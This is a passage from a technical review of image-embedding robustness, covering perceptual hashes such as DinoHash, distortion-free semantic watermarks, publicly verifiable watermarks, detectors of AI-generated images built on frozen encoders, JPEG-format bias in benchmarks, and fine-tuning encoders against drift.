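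An edit flips a bit when the original embedding *v* and the edited one *v*′ lie on opposite sides of the hyperplane. Let θ be the angle between them. Only the part of *r* in the plane of *v* and *v*′ affects the two signs, and that part is equally likely to point in any direction. The first sign changes at the line perpendicular to *v*, and the second at the line perpendicular to *v*′. These two lines also meet at the angle θ. They divide the circle of directions into four arcs, and the signs differ in two opposite arcs of size θ. Therefore

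$$P(\text{flip})=\frac{2\theta}{2\pi}=\frac{\theta}{\pi}.$$

Goemans and Williamson had used this relation for an optimisation problem, and Charikar (2002) turned it into a hashing method in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*.

If the embeddings of an image and its edited version have a cosine similarity of 0.99, the angle between them is 8.1 degrees and about 4.5% of the bits flip, or 4.3 of 96. At 0.95, the angle is 18.2 degrees and about 10% flip, or 9.7 of 96. Even at 0.999, an average of 1.4 bits flip.

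### Setting the threshold

Since a few bits nearly always flip, the system has to accept codes that differ slightly. Suppose that two unrelated images agree on each bit with probability ½, independently of the other bits. The number of differing bits then follows a binomial distribution. If the system accepts up to *d* differences in *k* bits, its false-match rate is

$$p=\frac{1}{2^k}\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{k}{i}.$$

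For 96 bits, this gives the following trade-off. The last two columns assume random hyperplanes:

| Differences allowed | Unrelated images accepted | Copies accepted at cosine 0.95 | Copies accepted at cosine 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 in 6 quintillion | 23% | Under 0.1% |
| 17 | 1 in 20 billion | 99% | 30% |
| 22 | 1 in 21 million | Over 99.9% | 77% |

A registry of 100 million images, which needs a false-match rate of about 1 in 10 billion, could allow 17 differences. It would then find nearly all copies with a cosine of 0.95 but miss most of those at 0.80.

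These rates depend on unrelated images sharing only half their bits, which isn't true of raw embeddings. Different photographs have an average cosine of 0.47 in CLIP. At that similarity, a random hyperplane would give two photographs different bits only 34% of the time, so they would share about 63 of 96 bits. Allowing up to 22 differences would then accept about 1 in 100 such pairs instead of 1 in 21 million.

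### A hash built on DINOv2

Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, avoid this problem by centring the embeddings before taking signs. Their hash, DinoHash, works as follows:

1. A base-size DINOv2 computes the 768-number embedding.
2. The system subtracts the average embedding of a training collection and keeps the result's values along 96 principal components. These are uncorrelated directions in which embeddings vary most.
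3. Each value becomes 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative.
4. The system counts the bits that match a stored code and accepts the image if the count reaches a threshold.

The researchers also trained the model further on DiffusionDB, a collection of AI-generated images, for 20,000 steps of 256 images each. They first trained it to give an image and a slightly altered copy the same code, but it learned to give every image the same code, which satisfies that goal perfectly. They then used the original model's code for the unaltered image as a fixed target. The final loss compares this target with the new model's output for both versions, and weights the comparison for the unaltered image 500 times as heavily.

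This training used copies with small pixel changes, not JPEG files or crops. Singhi and colleagues don't compare the hash's accuracy on ordinary edits before and after training, so it is unclear how much of that accuracy comes from DINOv2 itself.

### Why a raw cosine doesn't predict the flips

The θ/π formula applies to random hyperplanes and to the vectors that the system actually hashes. DinoHash changes both. First, centring enlarges the angles. If *c* is the raw cosine between an image and its edited version and *m* is the average cosine between different images, the cosine after centring is approximately

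$$1-\frac{1-c}{1-m}.$$

With *c* = 0.95 and *m* = 0.47, it falls to 0.91. Random hyperplanes would then flip 14% of the bits instead of 10%.

Second, each principal component gives one bit, however much or little embeddings vary along it. Suppose that an edit typically changes every component by 0.01. For normally distributed values, a component with a standard deviation of 0.10 flips about 3% of the time, and one with a standard deviation of 0.02 flips about 15% of the time. The edit contributes equally to the raw cosine in both. (Whitening, which Singhi and colleagues also apply, divides each value by its standard deviation. This leaves its sign unchanged, so it has no effect on the bits.)

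Third, the hash discards 672 of the 768 dimensions, along with any drift in them. An edit can therefore flip more or fewer bits than you would expect from its raw cosine, and the only way to find out which is to count the flipped bits.

### How accurate the hash is

Singhi and colleagues made that count on a million images, but only for combinations of edits. In every test, they cropped 20% from each side of the image, which left 36% of its area, and then compressed it as a JPEG at quality 30. Next, they changed the brightness or contrast by up to 30%, blurred the image, or applied a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. In a harder version, they also erased a square and added text.

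Averaged over the tests, DinoHash preserved 12% more bits than earlier hashes and watermarks, including Apple's NeuralHash. All the methods were about equally robust to changes in brightness and contrast. The paper shows the results for individual tests only as charts, and it doesn't test JPEG compression or cropping separately. DinoHash is therefore a promising hash for screenshots and similar copies, but the tests can't show which edit causes most of its errors.

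The false-match rates are less certain than the bit accuracies. Singhi and colleagues consider the rates too small to measure, so they calculate them from the binomial formula. But a million images form about 500 billion pairs, enough to check rates as low as 1 in 10 billion. A check would have been useful because the formula assumes independent bits, and uncorrelated bits can still depend on one another. Similar pictures also probably share more than half their bits. Near-identical pictures caused most of the problems in the registry that Kazempourradi and colleagues tested.

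The formula also has a small error. The system accepts an image when the number of matching bits equals or exceeds the threshold, but the formula counts only the cases where it exceeds the threshold. At a threshold of 74 matching bits, this understates the false-match rate by a factor of 3.5.

The model page for proteus-photos' *DINOHash* now recommends a 512-bit version for the base-size encoder and offers 96 bits for the small one. At a false-match rate of 1 in 10 million, a system could allow about 38% of the bits to differ with 512 independent bits, compared with 23% with 96. However, edits flip the extra bits more easily because they come from components with less variation.

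### A watermark that leaves the pixels alone

A hash needs a registry with a code for every image. A watermark needs only a key, and Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026), in *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*, use embeddings to create one without altering any pixels:

1. An image generator produces several candidates for the same prompt.
2. An encoder embeds each candidate, and random hyperplanes convert the embedding to a code of 4 to 12 bits.
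3. A secret key gives every possible code a score between 0 and 1 that looks random.
4. The service publishes a candidate whose code has a high score.

To check an image, the key holder recomputes its code and looks up the score for that code. Ordinary images score 0.5 on average. If eight candidates all have different codes, the highest of their scores averages 8/9, or about 0.89.

When candidates share codes, the service chooses the code *c* with the largest value of $\log F(c)/n_c$, where *F*(*c*) is the code's score and $n_c$ is the number of candidates that have it. It then picks one of the candidates with that code at random. Averaged over all possible keys, this rule selects each of the *N* candidates with probability exactly 1/*N*. The published images therefore have the same distribution as the generator's ordinary output, so on average the watermark does not reduce image quality.

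The disadvantage is that one image provides very little evidence. A threshold of 0.8 also accepts 20% of unwatermarked images. Yossef and colleagues prove that any method that chooses among *N* independent candidates has a detection rate of at most *N* times its false-positive rate. With 32 candidates and a false-positive rate of 1 in 10 million, such a method would detect at most 32 in 10 million watermarked images. They therefore recommend averaging the scores of several images from one source, such as a social media account.

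### Compression against crops

The watermark survives an edit if the whole code stays the same. For *M* random hyperplanes, the probability is

$$\left(1-\frac{\theta}{\pi}\right)^M.$$

At a cosine similarity of 0.99, a 4-bit code survives 83% of the time, but a 12-bit code only 58%. To compensate, the detector also tries codes with one bit changed if the embedding lies close to that bit's hyperplane. Across 20 ordinary edits, this raised average detection from 65.6% to 72.9% for 12-bit codes.

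The table gives results for single images with 32 candidates and 12-bit codes, at a threshold that accepts 20% of unedited ordinary images. "Still detected" is the share of images detected before the edit that were also detected after it.

| Edit | Detected after the edit | Still detected |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | 88.3% | 96.7% |
| Brightness × 0.8 | 89.9% | 98.6% |
| Brightness × 1.2 | 86.4% | 94.6% |
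| Contrast × 0.8 | 90.0% | 98.6% |
| Contrast × 1.2 | 87.0% | 95.2% |
| Central crop, 75% | 48.3% | 52.0% |
| Central crop, 50% | 29.4% | 30.7% |
| Shift by 8 pixels | 70.0% | 76.1% |
| Shift by 32 pixels | 55.1% | 59.6% |

Compression and changes of tone hardly reduce detection. Brightening or raising the contrast reduces it slightly more than darkening or lowering the contrast, perhaps because more pixels are clipped. After the 50% crop, the detector recognises 29.4% of watermarked images, not far above the 20% of unwatermarked images it would accept by mistake.

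Averaging over more images doesn't solve the problem with crops. For batches of ten at a false-positive rate of 1%, the detection rate was 100% without edits, 93.3% after compression and changes in appearance, and 33.9% after crops and shifts.

Watermarks built into the generator do better on the milder edits. Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, which mark the random noise that a generator starts from, were detected in every image after JPEG compression and changes in brightness and contrast. On crops and shifts, Tree-Ring averaged 46.7% and Gaussian Shading 27.4%, compared with 48.2% for the embedding-based watermark. The main advantage of the embedding-based watermark is that it doesn't need access to the generator's internals. The researchers used it with OpenAI's image service, but their strongest version has to generate 32 images for each one it publishes.

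### What fine-tuning changed in DINOv2

The watermark needs an encoder that gives different images from the same prompt different codes. Yossef and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 to pull edited versions of one image together and push apart images that the generator had made from one prompt. They then measured average cosines between edited versions of 200 real photographs, at JPEG qualities from 35 to 95 and with mild crops combined with colour changes. The relative drift here compares these cosines with those between different images that Stable Diffusion 2.1 made from the same prompt:

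| Encoder | Cosine, JPEG | Cosine, crop and colour | Cosine, same prompt | Relative drift, JPEG | Relative drift, crop and colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.959 | 0.964 | 0.863 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| DINOv2, base size | 0.974 | 0.954 | 0.634 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| DINOv3 L/16 | 0.976 | 0.972 | 0.651 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2 | 0.985 | 0.937 | 0.222 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

Fine-tuning halved DINOv2's relative drift under JPEG compression. Under crops and colour changes, the raw cosine got worse, but relative drift improved because the embeddings of different images moved much farther apart. The comparison is approximate because it combines real photographs with generated pictures. The DINOv3 figures provide some of the missing drift measurements for newer encoders.

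The fine-tuning included JPEG compression and tone changes but no crops, which may partly explain the watermark's weakness. But it did include shifts, and a 32-pixel shift still removed 40% of the detections. A more basic reason may be that images from the same prompt often differ in layout. An encoder that learns to tell them apart by layout will also respond when a crop changes the layout.

Yossef and colleagues showed how much the choice of encoder matters by testing two replacements for theirs, one that represents style and one that represents depth. After a horizontal flip, the style encoder kept 89.5% of detections and the depth encoder 25.9%. After an edit that turned the image into a watercolour, the style encoder kept 25.2% and the depth encoder 88.5%.

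### Could anyone check a watermark?

Only the key holder can check this watermark. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, asked whether a watermark could survive ordinary edits and let everyone check it, but still be impossible to forge. Their proposal relies on digital signatures, which an owner creates with a secret key and anyone can verify with a public one. The argument has five premises:

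1. **The signature must cover something that survives edits.** A signature of the exact pixels becomes invalid after any change, including the addition of the watermark itself. The owner therefore signs the image's embedding *e*.
2. **The image must carry both the signature and the signed embedding.** Someone who checks an edited copy can compute only its new embedding *e*′, and the signature doesn't fit that. The watermark has to supply the original *e*.
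3. **The check has two parts.** The signature must be valid for *e*, and *e*′ must be close enough to *e*. Without the second part, a valid signature could accompany the wrong picture.
4. **The watermark must have enough room.** Its capacity must be at least the length of the signature plus the length of the embedding.
5. **The embedding must be robust and collision-resistant.** Edited versions of an image must count as similar, and nobody must be able to find a different image that also does.

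Fairoze and colleagues prove that a public watermark exists if these components exist. A forger would have to forge the signature or find a different image with a matching embedding. The watermark survives the edits that both the embedding and the hidden message survive, and its failure rate is at most about the sum of their failure rates.

Needing both the watermark and the embedding to survive is a limitation. The results of Kazempourradi and colleagues imply that their watermark and the small DINOv2 both worked for only about 54% of copies. The embedding might do better in verification, because it only has to match one signed embedding, which allows a looser threshold than a search of almost 100,000 images.

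### Which component is missing

Digital signatures already exist, and at the usual level of security they need at least 384 to 3,072 bits, depending on the type. The watermark's capacity is a harder problem, since the public watermark that Fairoze and colleagues consider carries at most about 200 bits. DINOv2's raw embedding alone would need 24,576 bits, or 6,144 at 8 bits per number. A 96-bit hash with a 384-bit signature would need 480 bits, which is still more than the watermark can carry. Fairoze and colleagues expect capacity to grow, and they note that the watermark could instead carry a reference to a database.

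They also suggest a hash that stays exactly the same after an edit, so the image would not need to carry the embedding. This is difficult because, by the bit-flip formula, all 96 bits stay the same only about 1% of the time with random hyperplanes and a cosine of 0.99.

The researchers consider the embedding the missing component. On a standard set of strongly edited photographs, the best DINOv2 model scored 0.990 and the best SSCD model 0.986, where the score is the probability that a true copy ranks above an unrelated image. These are good results for search, but a public check also has to withstand deliberate manipulation, and none of the encoders they tested came close. Models that performed better on ordinary edits tended to be slightly more resistant to manipulation, which gives the researchers some hope for future encoders.

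Their argument is convincing for this design but, as they acknowledge, doesn't rule out others. It also doesn't depend on JPEG compression or brightness changes causing much drift, since an encoder could be unaffected by both and still fail the fifth premise.

Later work has mainly tried to fit more bits into the watermark. *README* (2025) divides an image into 64 parts and hides 64 bits in each, or 4,096 in total, which is enough for a full signature and error-correction data. The signature covers the perceptual hash pHash instead of a learned embedding, so it inherits pHash's sensitivity to crops and, according to *MONET*, to flips and colour shifts.

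*MetaSeal* (2025) hides the signature as a pattern similar to a QR code, with error correction that can recover damaged parts. It also notes that features computed from a marked image may not match those of the original, which is the difficulty behind the second premise.

For text, *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) builds tolerance for changes into the signature and proves that the result is robust and unforgeable. That approach doesn't transfer directly to images because compression can change nearly every pixel at once. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (October 2026) still described the image scheme as possible in principle but impractical without more robust embeddings.

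## Detecting AI-generated images from embeddings

Watermarks identify only the generated images that carry one. For other images, many detectors now look for signs of generation in the embeddings of a frozen encoder, whose weights are not changed after pretraining. Some use a small classifier trained on the embeddings of real and generated images. Others need no training. They edit the image slightly and use the size of the change in its embedding to judge whether it was generated.

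### Classifiers on frozen embeddings

Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) popularised the first approach in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*. They began by testing a network that other researchers had trained end to end on 720,000 images, half real and half from ProGAN, an early image generator. It correctly classified 99.6% of real photographs but only 3% of images from a latent diffusion model, a newer kind of generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. The network had learned ProGAN's pixel patterns and classified anything without them as real.

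Ojha and colleagues instead embedded the same training images with CLIP ViT-L/14 and kept the encoder frozen. One version of their detector compares an image with its nearest real and generated training images by cosine similarity and assigns the label of the closer ones. The other trains a linear classifier on the embeddings. Averaged over 19 test sets, nearest neighbours reached 84.3% accuracy and the linear classifier 81.4%, compared with 69.6% for the better of two end-to-end networks. Training all of CLIP's weights on the ProGAN images gave only 60.6%, so the advantage came from keeping the encoder frozen.

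Newer detectors do much better. On the same benchmark, *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) reports 97.3% for a detector trained only on ProGAN images. In *SSAFE*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on frozen embeddings from PE-Core, Meta's vision-language encoder. It scored 88.5% on AIGIBench, a harder benchmark, while Ojha and colleagues' method, trained on the same 288,000 images, scored 72.5%. Training the classifier on only 10,000 images selected from more varied sources raised its score to 89.4%.

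That last detector recognised 98.6% of real images and 80.1% of generated ones. If a platform received 10,000 images, 100 of them generated, the detector would catch about 80 of the generated images at these rates but also flag about 139 real ones. Most of the images it flagged would therefore be real.

Researchers disagree about which encoder to use. Lee and colleagues found that vision-language encoders separate real from generated images much better than the DINO family does. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports the opposite trend, with DINOv3-based detectors taking nearly all the top places on the latest robustness benchmark.

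Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, compared several encoders under identical conditions. For each encoder, they trained a linear classifier on images from one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and tested it on images from ten generators. The table gives the average AUC, the probability that a generated image is scored as more suspicious than a real one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

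| Encoder | Type | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | Vision-language | 0.849 |
| MetaCLIP 1 | Vision-language | 0.926 |
| MetaCLIP 2 | Vision-language | 0.969 |
| DINOv3, base size | Self-supervised | 0.896 |
| DINOv3, large | Self-supervised | 0.941 |
| DINOv3, 7 billion parameters | Self-supervised | 0.988 |

Encoders that learned from captions overlap with those that didn't, and the differences within each group are as large as those between the groups. An encoder's size and training data may matter more than whether it learned from captions.

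### Drift as the signal

Training-free detectors need no generated images at all. An early one, by He, Chen and Ho (2024), in *RIGID*, adds random noise to the image and computes

$$s(x)=\cos\big(f(x),\,f(x+\lambda\delta)\big),$$

where *f* is DINOv2, δ is noise with a standard deviation of 1, and λ sets its strength. He and colleagues observed that noise moves the embeddings of generated images farther, so a low score suggests generation. They typically set the threshold so that about 95% of real images pass. The average AUC was 0.867 for nine generators of ImageNet-style pictures and 0.877 for seven generators of bedroom pictures.

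Choi and colleagues replaced the noise with an edit to the image's own fine detail. Their November 2025 method, WaRPAD, works as follows:

1. It resizes the image to a square 896 or 1,344 pixels wide and cuts this into 16 or 36 tiles of 224 by 224 pixels.
2. It extracts each tile's fine detail *H* with a Haar wavelet transform, which separates an image into block averages and the differences from them.
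3. It subtracts a tenth of that detail and embeds the tile before and after.
4. It averages the cosine similarities over all *n* tiles:

$$S(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(f(x_i),\,f(x_i-0.1\,H(x_i))\big)$$

The method uses two levels of Haar transform, so each block average covers 4 by 4 pixels. The edit moves every pixel a tenth of the way towards the average of its block. For example, a pixel with a value of 120 in a block that averages 100 becomes 118, a change few people would notice.

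DINOv2 was trained on random crops. Cropping and resizing alter fine detail, so Choi and colleagues reason that DINOv2 has learned to ignore these small changes in real photographs. Generators produce somewhat different fine detail, so DINOv2 may not ignore small changes in generated images. Small tiles should make this difference between real and generated images clearer, because each tile imitates a crop.

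Tests with other encoders partly support this explanation. On the Synthbuster benchmark, the AUC was 0.834 with DINOv2, 0.802 with CLIP, and 0.743 and 0.707 with two older self-supervised encoders trained to match different crops of the same image. It was 0.620 and 0.486 with two encoders trained to fill in hidden parts of an image. The explanation does not directly predict CLIP's high score, because CLIP's training compares images only with texts. However, matching different crops of an image to the same caption may indirectly teach a similar tolerance.

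These are the average AUCs on the three main benchmarks, with the noise method as Choi and colleagues reimplemented it:

| Benchmark | Real images | Generators | Noise method | WaRPAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthbuster | Unprocessed camera photographs | 9 | 0.587 | 0.834 |
| GenImage | ImageNet photographs | 8 | 0.820 | 0.946 |
| Deepfake-LSUN-Bedroom | Bedroom photographs | 10 | 0.861 | 0.934 |

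WaRPAD fails on some generators, which the averages don't show. On Synthbuster, it scored 0.999 for GLIDE but 0.422 for DALL-E 3, which is worse than guessing. With only the wavelet edit or only the tiles, its Synthbuster result was 0.66 or lower.

The choice of wavelet matters just as much. With most alternatives to Haar, the result was close to 0.5. The best resizing width also differed between benchmarks. The method is training-free in that no weights change, but finding settings that work still requires labelled examples.

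### When generated images drift less

The noise method shows what can go wrong with such settings. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* tested it on 800 real and 700 generated images from GenImage. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the original and the noisy version, where noise strength is a fraction of the full pixel range:

| Images | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.30 |
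|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.9952 | 0.9465 | 0.389 |
| BigGAN | 0.9623 | 0.8109 | 0.418 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.9948 | 0.9568 | 0.650 |

At a strength of 0.05, noise moves the embeddings of Stable Diffusion's images less than those of real photographs. The method assumes the opposite, so its AUC for this generator falls to about 0.41, and to 0.15 at a strength of 0.30.

The order reverses because drift grows faster for real photographs than for Stable Diffusion images as the noise increases. Between strengths of 0.01 and 0.05, the average gap between the cosine and 1 grows about elevenfold for real photographs, from 0.0048 to 0.0535, but only about eightfold for Stable Diffusion. Reducing the noise to 0.01 restores the expected order for all seven generators, though only barely for Stable Diffusion, with an AUC of 0.53. Anyone building a detector based on drift therefore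 needs to check whether real or generated images drift more for each family of generators, as well as what threshold separates them.

### Fake or JPEG?

Many detection datasets store real images as JPEGs and generated ones as lossless PNGs. A detector can then score well just by recognising JPEG compression. This is a serious risk for classifiers trained on embeddings, because a linear classifier can predict the JPEG setting from many encoders' embeddings.

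*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss et al., 2024) demonstrated the problem with ResNet-50 detectors trained end to end on GenImage. The dataset's real images come from ImageNet, where most have a JPEG quality of 96, and its generated images are uncompressed. Compressing the generated test images, even at quality 95, made the detectors classify many more of them as real.

That result alone is ambiguous, because compression might simply destroy the signs of generation. The researchers therefore also compressed real photographs of faces that had been stored as PNG files. These contain no signs of generation to destroy, so compression should not have made them look more real to a sound detector. For a detector trained on images from Midjourney, it did:

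| Version of the real photographs | Correctly classified as real |
|---|---|
| Uncompressed PNG | 80.5% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.8% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.9% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 99.95% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100% |

Grommelt and colleagues then trained new detectors on real images of quality 96 and generated images that they had compressed at the same quality. Averaged over all pairs of training and test generators, accuracy rose from 53.9% to 67.2% on test images at quality 95, but only from 50.6% to 55.1% at quality 60. Matching the compression therefore removed a false clue but did not make the detectors robust to strong compression.

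Image size was a second false clue, because each generator in GenImage produces squares of one size while real photographs vary. When the researchers matched both size and compression, average accuracy across the generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet-50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for a transformer, even though the training set shrank from about 320,000 images to 75,000. Accuracy instead fell by about 7 points for detectors trained on Stable Diffusion and tested on Wukong, whose images have the same size. Those detectors had probably gained accuracy on the original benchmark by recognising size.

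The experiment used fully trained networks, so it doesn't measure how much a classifier on frozen embeddings relies on compression. But it does show that a high score on the original GenImage is weak evidence that a detector works. In another example, He and colleagues measured an AUC of only 0.54 for DIRE on ImageNet-style pictures, although its published results were nearly perfect. They attribute the difference to mismatched formats in the original tests.

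### Matched formats in newer benchmarks

Researchers now deal with the mismatch in several ways. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) compresses GenImage's generated images at close to the quality of the real ones. It also uses Synthbuster, where neither the real nor the generated images are compressed, and images from social networks, where both were processed similarly. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports results separately for datasets with compressed and uncompressed real images. Cozzolino and colleagues trained on the corrected GenImage and tested with unprocessed camera photographs as the real images.

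*How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* re-saves every image at quality 95. This changed the AUCs by at most 0.01, but it changed a conclusion about robustness. One score is based on how well a generator's own network can reconstruct an image. Before re-saving, its AUC appeared to improve under compression, from 0.740 to 0.762 at quality 50. After re-saving, the increase was only half as large, and nearly all of it came from BigGAN. Re-saving is only a partial remedy, since the real images have then been compressed twice and the generated ones once.

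The three benchmarks used to test WaRPAD have different weaknesses. In GenImage, real and generated images differ in both format and size. In the bedroom collection, all images are 256 pixels wide, but the real ones were JPEGs. Synthbuster removes the difference in compression but not the one in size. WaRPAD's AUC for Stable Diffusion 1.4 is 0.958 on Synthbuster and 0.940 on GenImage, which suggests that it doesn't mainly detect compression. The noise method's AUC falls from 0.682 on GenImage to 0.446 on Synthbuster, so its GenImage result is more doubtful, although the two benchmarks also differ in their photographs and prompts.

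Image size may have helped WaRPAD on GenImage. Its AUC falls as the generated images get larger, from 0.998 at 128 pixels to 0.981 to 0.991 at 256, 0.924 to 0.940 at 512, and 0.810 for Midjourney at 1,024. Smaller images need more enlargement, which leaves unusually smooth tiles. However, the newer generators also tend to produce the larger images, so their better quality could explain the same pattern. Size can't be the whole explanation, because WaRPAD still detects the 512-pixel images well, even though they are about as large as most of the real ones.

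### Accuracy after JPEG and other edits

Compression usually has little effect on detection once the formats match. In the test that saved every image at quality 95, the noise method's AUC was low to begin with, at 0.682, and changed little with further compression, to 0.673 at quality 70 and 0.675 at quality 50.

Choi and colleagues applied JPEG compression, central crops with resizing, and noise to both real and generated images. WaRPAD performed better than the other training-free methods, or close to them, in all three cases. A reconstruction-based method lost accuracy much faster under strong edits. The results appear only as curves averaged over the generators, so they don't show whether the edits made WaRPAD worse than guessing on generators it handles poorly, such as Midjourney.

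Classifiers trained on embeddings also work well on edited images. Ojha and colleagues' linear classifier remained fairly accurate after JPEG compression and blur, but its training images included both edits. Cozzolino and colleagues used no such edits in training, and their largest DINOv3 detector was still stable under resizing and under JPEG compression down to about quality 55. Strong blur and strong noise made it miss more generated images, but it still rarely flagged real ones.

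Shrinking every image to 224 pixels probably explains part of this stability. It also removes most of the fine detail that older detectors relied on, so the detector must be using coarser features.

### Do detection and camera recognition share a source?

Ramos and colleagues presume that vision-language encoders can detect generated images for the same reason that they can recognise cameras and compression settings, but they don't test this. It is plausible, since a generator also leaves marks on a picture without changing its subject.

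If they are right, the encoders whose embeddings carry the strongest traces of image processing should also be the best detectors. The comparison by Lee and colleagues seems to fit this, because vision-language encoders had the strongest traces and detected generated images best. But the real images came from stock-photo sites, and the generated ones did not. Lee and colleagues matched the two groups by subject, but stock photographs have been edited and compressed in their own ways. An encoder whose embeddings reflect that processing would separate the two groups even if the embeddings contained no information about whether an image was generated.

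DINOv3's success fits the idea less well, because self-supervised encoders generally had the weakest processing traces. This evidence isn't decisive either, since Ramos and colleagues tested DINOv2, not DINOv3.

Vision-language encoders may instead learn to recognize AI-generated images from captions. Cai, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* that some captions on the web label pictures as AI-generated, so an encoder can learn the distinction directly. Such knowledge would not depend on cameras or JPEG settings. They initialized a linear classifier with the embeddings of texts that describe real and AI-generated images, which raised its average accuracy with Meta's Perception Encoder from 84.8% to 92.9%.

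The most direct evidence on what detectors use comes from Cozzolino and colleagues. They used a diffusion model to turn 1,000 real photographs partly into noise and then remove the noise. With a moderate amount of noise, this produces a generated image almost identical to the photograph. As the noise increased, the detector's score rose sharply before the images visibly changed. Passing photographs only through the network that Stable Diffusion uses to compress and decompress images rewrites every pixel, but it lowered the share correctly classified as real only from 97.9% to 95.5%.

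The researchers then swapped wave patterns between the photographs and their regenerated copies. The scores depended mostly on which image supplied the coarse patterns. Giving a regenerated copy the photograph's coarsest patterns (frequencies up to 0.05) was enough to change its classification from generated to real. If the unit is cycles per pixel, these waves are at least 20 pixels long, which is wider than two JPEG blocks, and mild compression preserves them well. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) also attributes DINOv3's success to coarse structure across the whole image.

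This partly supports Ramos and colleagues, since the detectors respond to how a picture was made and not only to its subject. But the evidence is against a shared source in any narrow sense. Traces of mild JPEG compression lie mostly in fine detail, and detection still works after new compression overwrites them. Camera traces could overlap more with the signs of generation, because cameras also differ in colour and tone. None of these studies tested for a shared source directly by removing from each embedding the directions that predict the camera and the compression setting, then measuring how much worse detection gets.

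### What a steadier encoder could lose

Ramos and colleagues found that training with colour changes, greyscale and blur weakened processing traces. These augmentations might also weaken the evidence that detectors use. The experiment's pairs of models, which differ only in these augmentations, would be ideal for checking this, but the researchers didn't test the models on generated images.

For classifiers on embeddings, the conflict looks avoidable. DINOv3 had the lowest error of the four encoders in the ImageNet-C comparison and is also one of the best encoders for detection. An encoder can apparently ignore compression and still represent the coarse irregularities of diffusion images. Making an encoder ignore routine colour and tone edits is riskier, because it could remove coarse information too.

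Detectors that measure drift need an encoder whose embeddings change at least somewhat when an image is edited. If every edited version had the same embedding as its original, every image would score exactly 1 and the detector couldn't tell real images from generated ones. WaRPAD needs an encoder that is steady for real photographs and less steady for generated ones. Training the encoder to be equally steady for both would improve search and copy detection, but it would remove the difference WaRPAD relies on.

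## Making embeddings steadier

Search engines, registries and watermark checks would work better if routine edits did not change embeddings. One option is to train an existing encoder a little further, and the others change only how a system uses the encoder.

### Fine-tuning against drift

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the encoder with two loss terms. Let *f* be the original encoder, *f*′ the copy, and *P*(*x*, *k*) the image *x* after an edit at setting *k*. Averaged over the training images, they minimised

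$$-\cos\big(f'(x),\,f'(P(x,k))\big)\;-\;\lambda\cos\big(f(x),\,f'(x)\big).$$

The first cosine is the robustness term, which pulls the edited image's embedding towards the unedited image's embedding. The second is the utility term, which keeps the copy close to the original encoder so that existing classifiers and text embeddings still work with it. Neither term needs labels, and a larger λ gives the utility term more weight.

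The researchers tried this on CLIP ViT-L/14 with 20,000 ImageNet training images. They trained for 50 passes over the images and drew a new JPEG quality between 30 and 70 for each pass. The table gives the average DivergenceRadius under JPEG compression and the zero-shot accuracy on unedited images:

| λ | DivergenceRadius | Accuracy on unedited images |
|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 0.084 | 68.4% |
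| 0 | 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 66.61% |
| 1 | 0.06 | 67.99% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 68.31% |

With λ = 1, the radius falls by almost 30% and accuracy falls by 0.4 points. Drift under JPEG compression also falls on Food101, even though all the training images came from ImageNet.

### Representation collapse

At λ = 0, nothing pushes the embeddings of different images apart. A model can then satisfy the robustness term perfectly by giving every image the same embedding, a failure called representation collapse. Such a model predicts the same class for every image, so its accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes is 0.1%. Singhi and colleagues encountered the same problem when they trained DinoHash.

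Low accuracy alone doesn't prove that the embeddings collapsed. If all the copy's embeddings rotated together, the robustness term would stay the same, but the text embeddings for the classes wouldn't rotate with them. Zero-shot accuracy could then fall to chance while image search worked as before. The distances between the embeddings of different images would show whether they had collapsed, but the paper doesn't report them. These distances matter for the other values of λ too, because if fine-tuning moved all the image embeddings 30% closer together, the radius would fall by 30% and relative drift would stay the same.

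Even a small λ should make complete collapse unattractive. Let *m* be the average cosine between different images and *c* the average cosine between an image and its compressed version. The best single embedding for all images has an average cosine of √*m* with the original embeddings, so its loss is −1 − λ√*m*. The unchanged encoder's loss is −*c* − λ. Collapse gives the lower loss only if

$$\lambda<\frac{1-c}{1-\sqrt m}.$$

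With *m* = 0.47 and *c* = 0.986, the limit is about 0.045. (If the paper's radii are really cosine values, it could be as high as 0.5.)

Liu and colleagues report no accuracy on edited images after fine-tuning, so they don't show that steadier embeddings lead to better answers. Before fine-tuning, JPEG compression lowered zero-shot accuracy from 68.4% to 65.1%. As a rough estimate, if that loss shrinks in proportion to the radius, accuracy on compressed images would rise to about 65.6% with λ = 1 or λ = 5. With λ = 0.5 it would fall to about 64.6%, because the general loss of accuracy outweighs the gain in stability.

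### Stability training

Older experiments did measure answers on edited images. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, minimised

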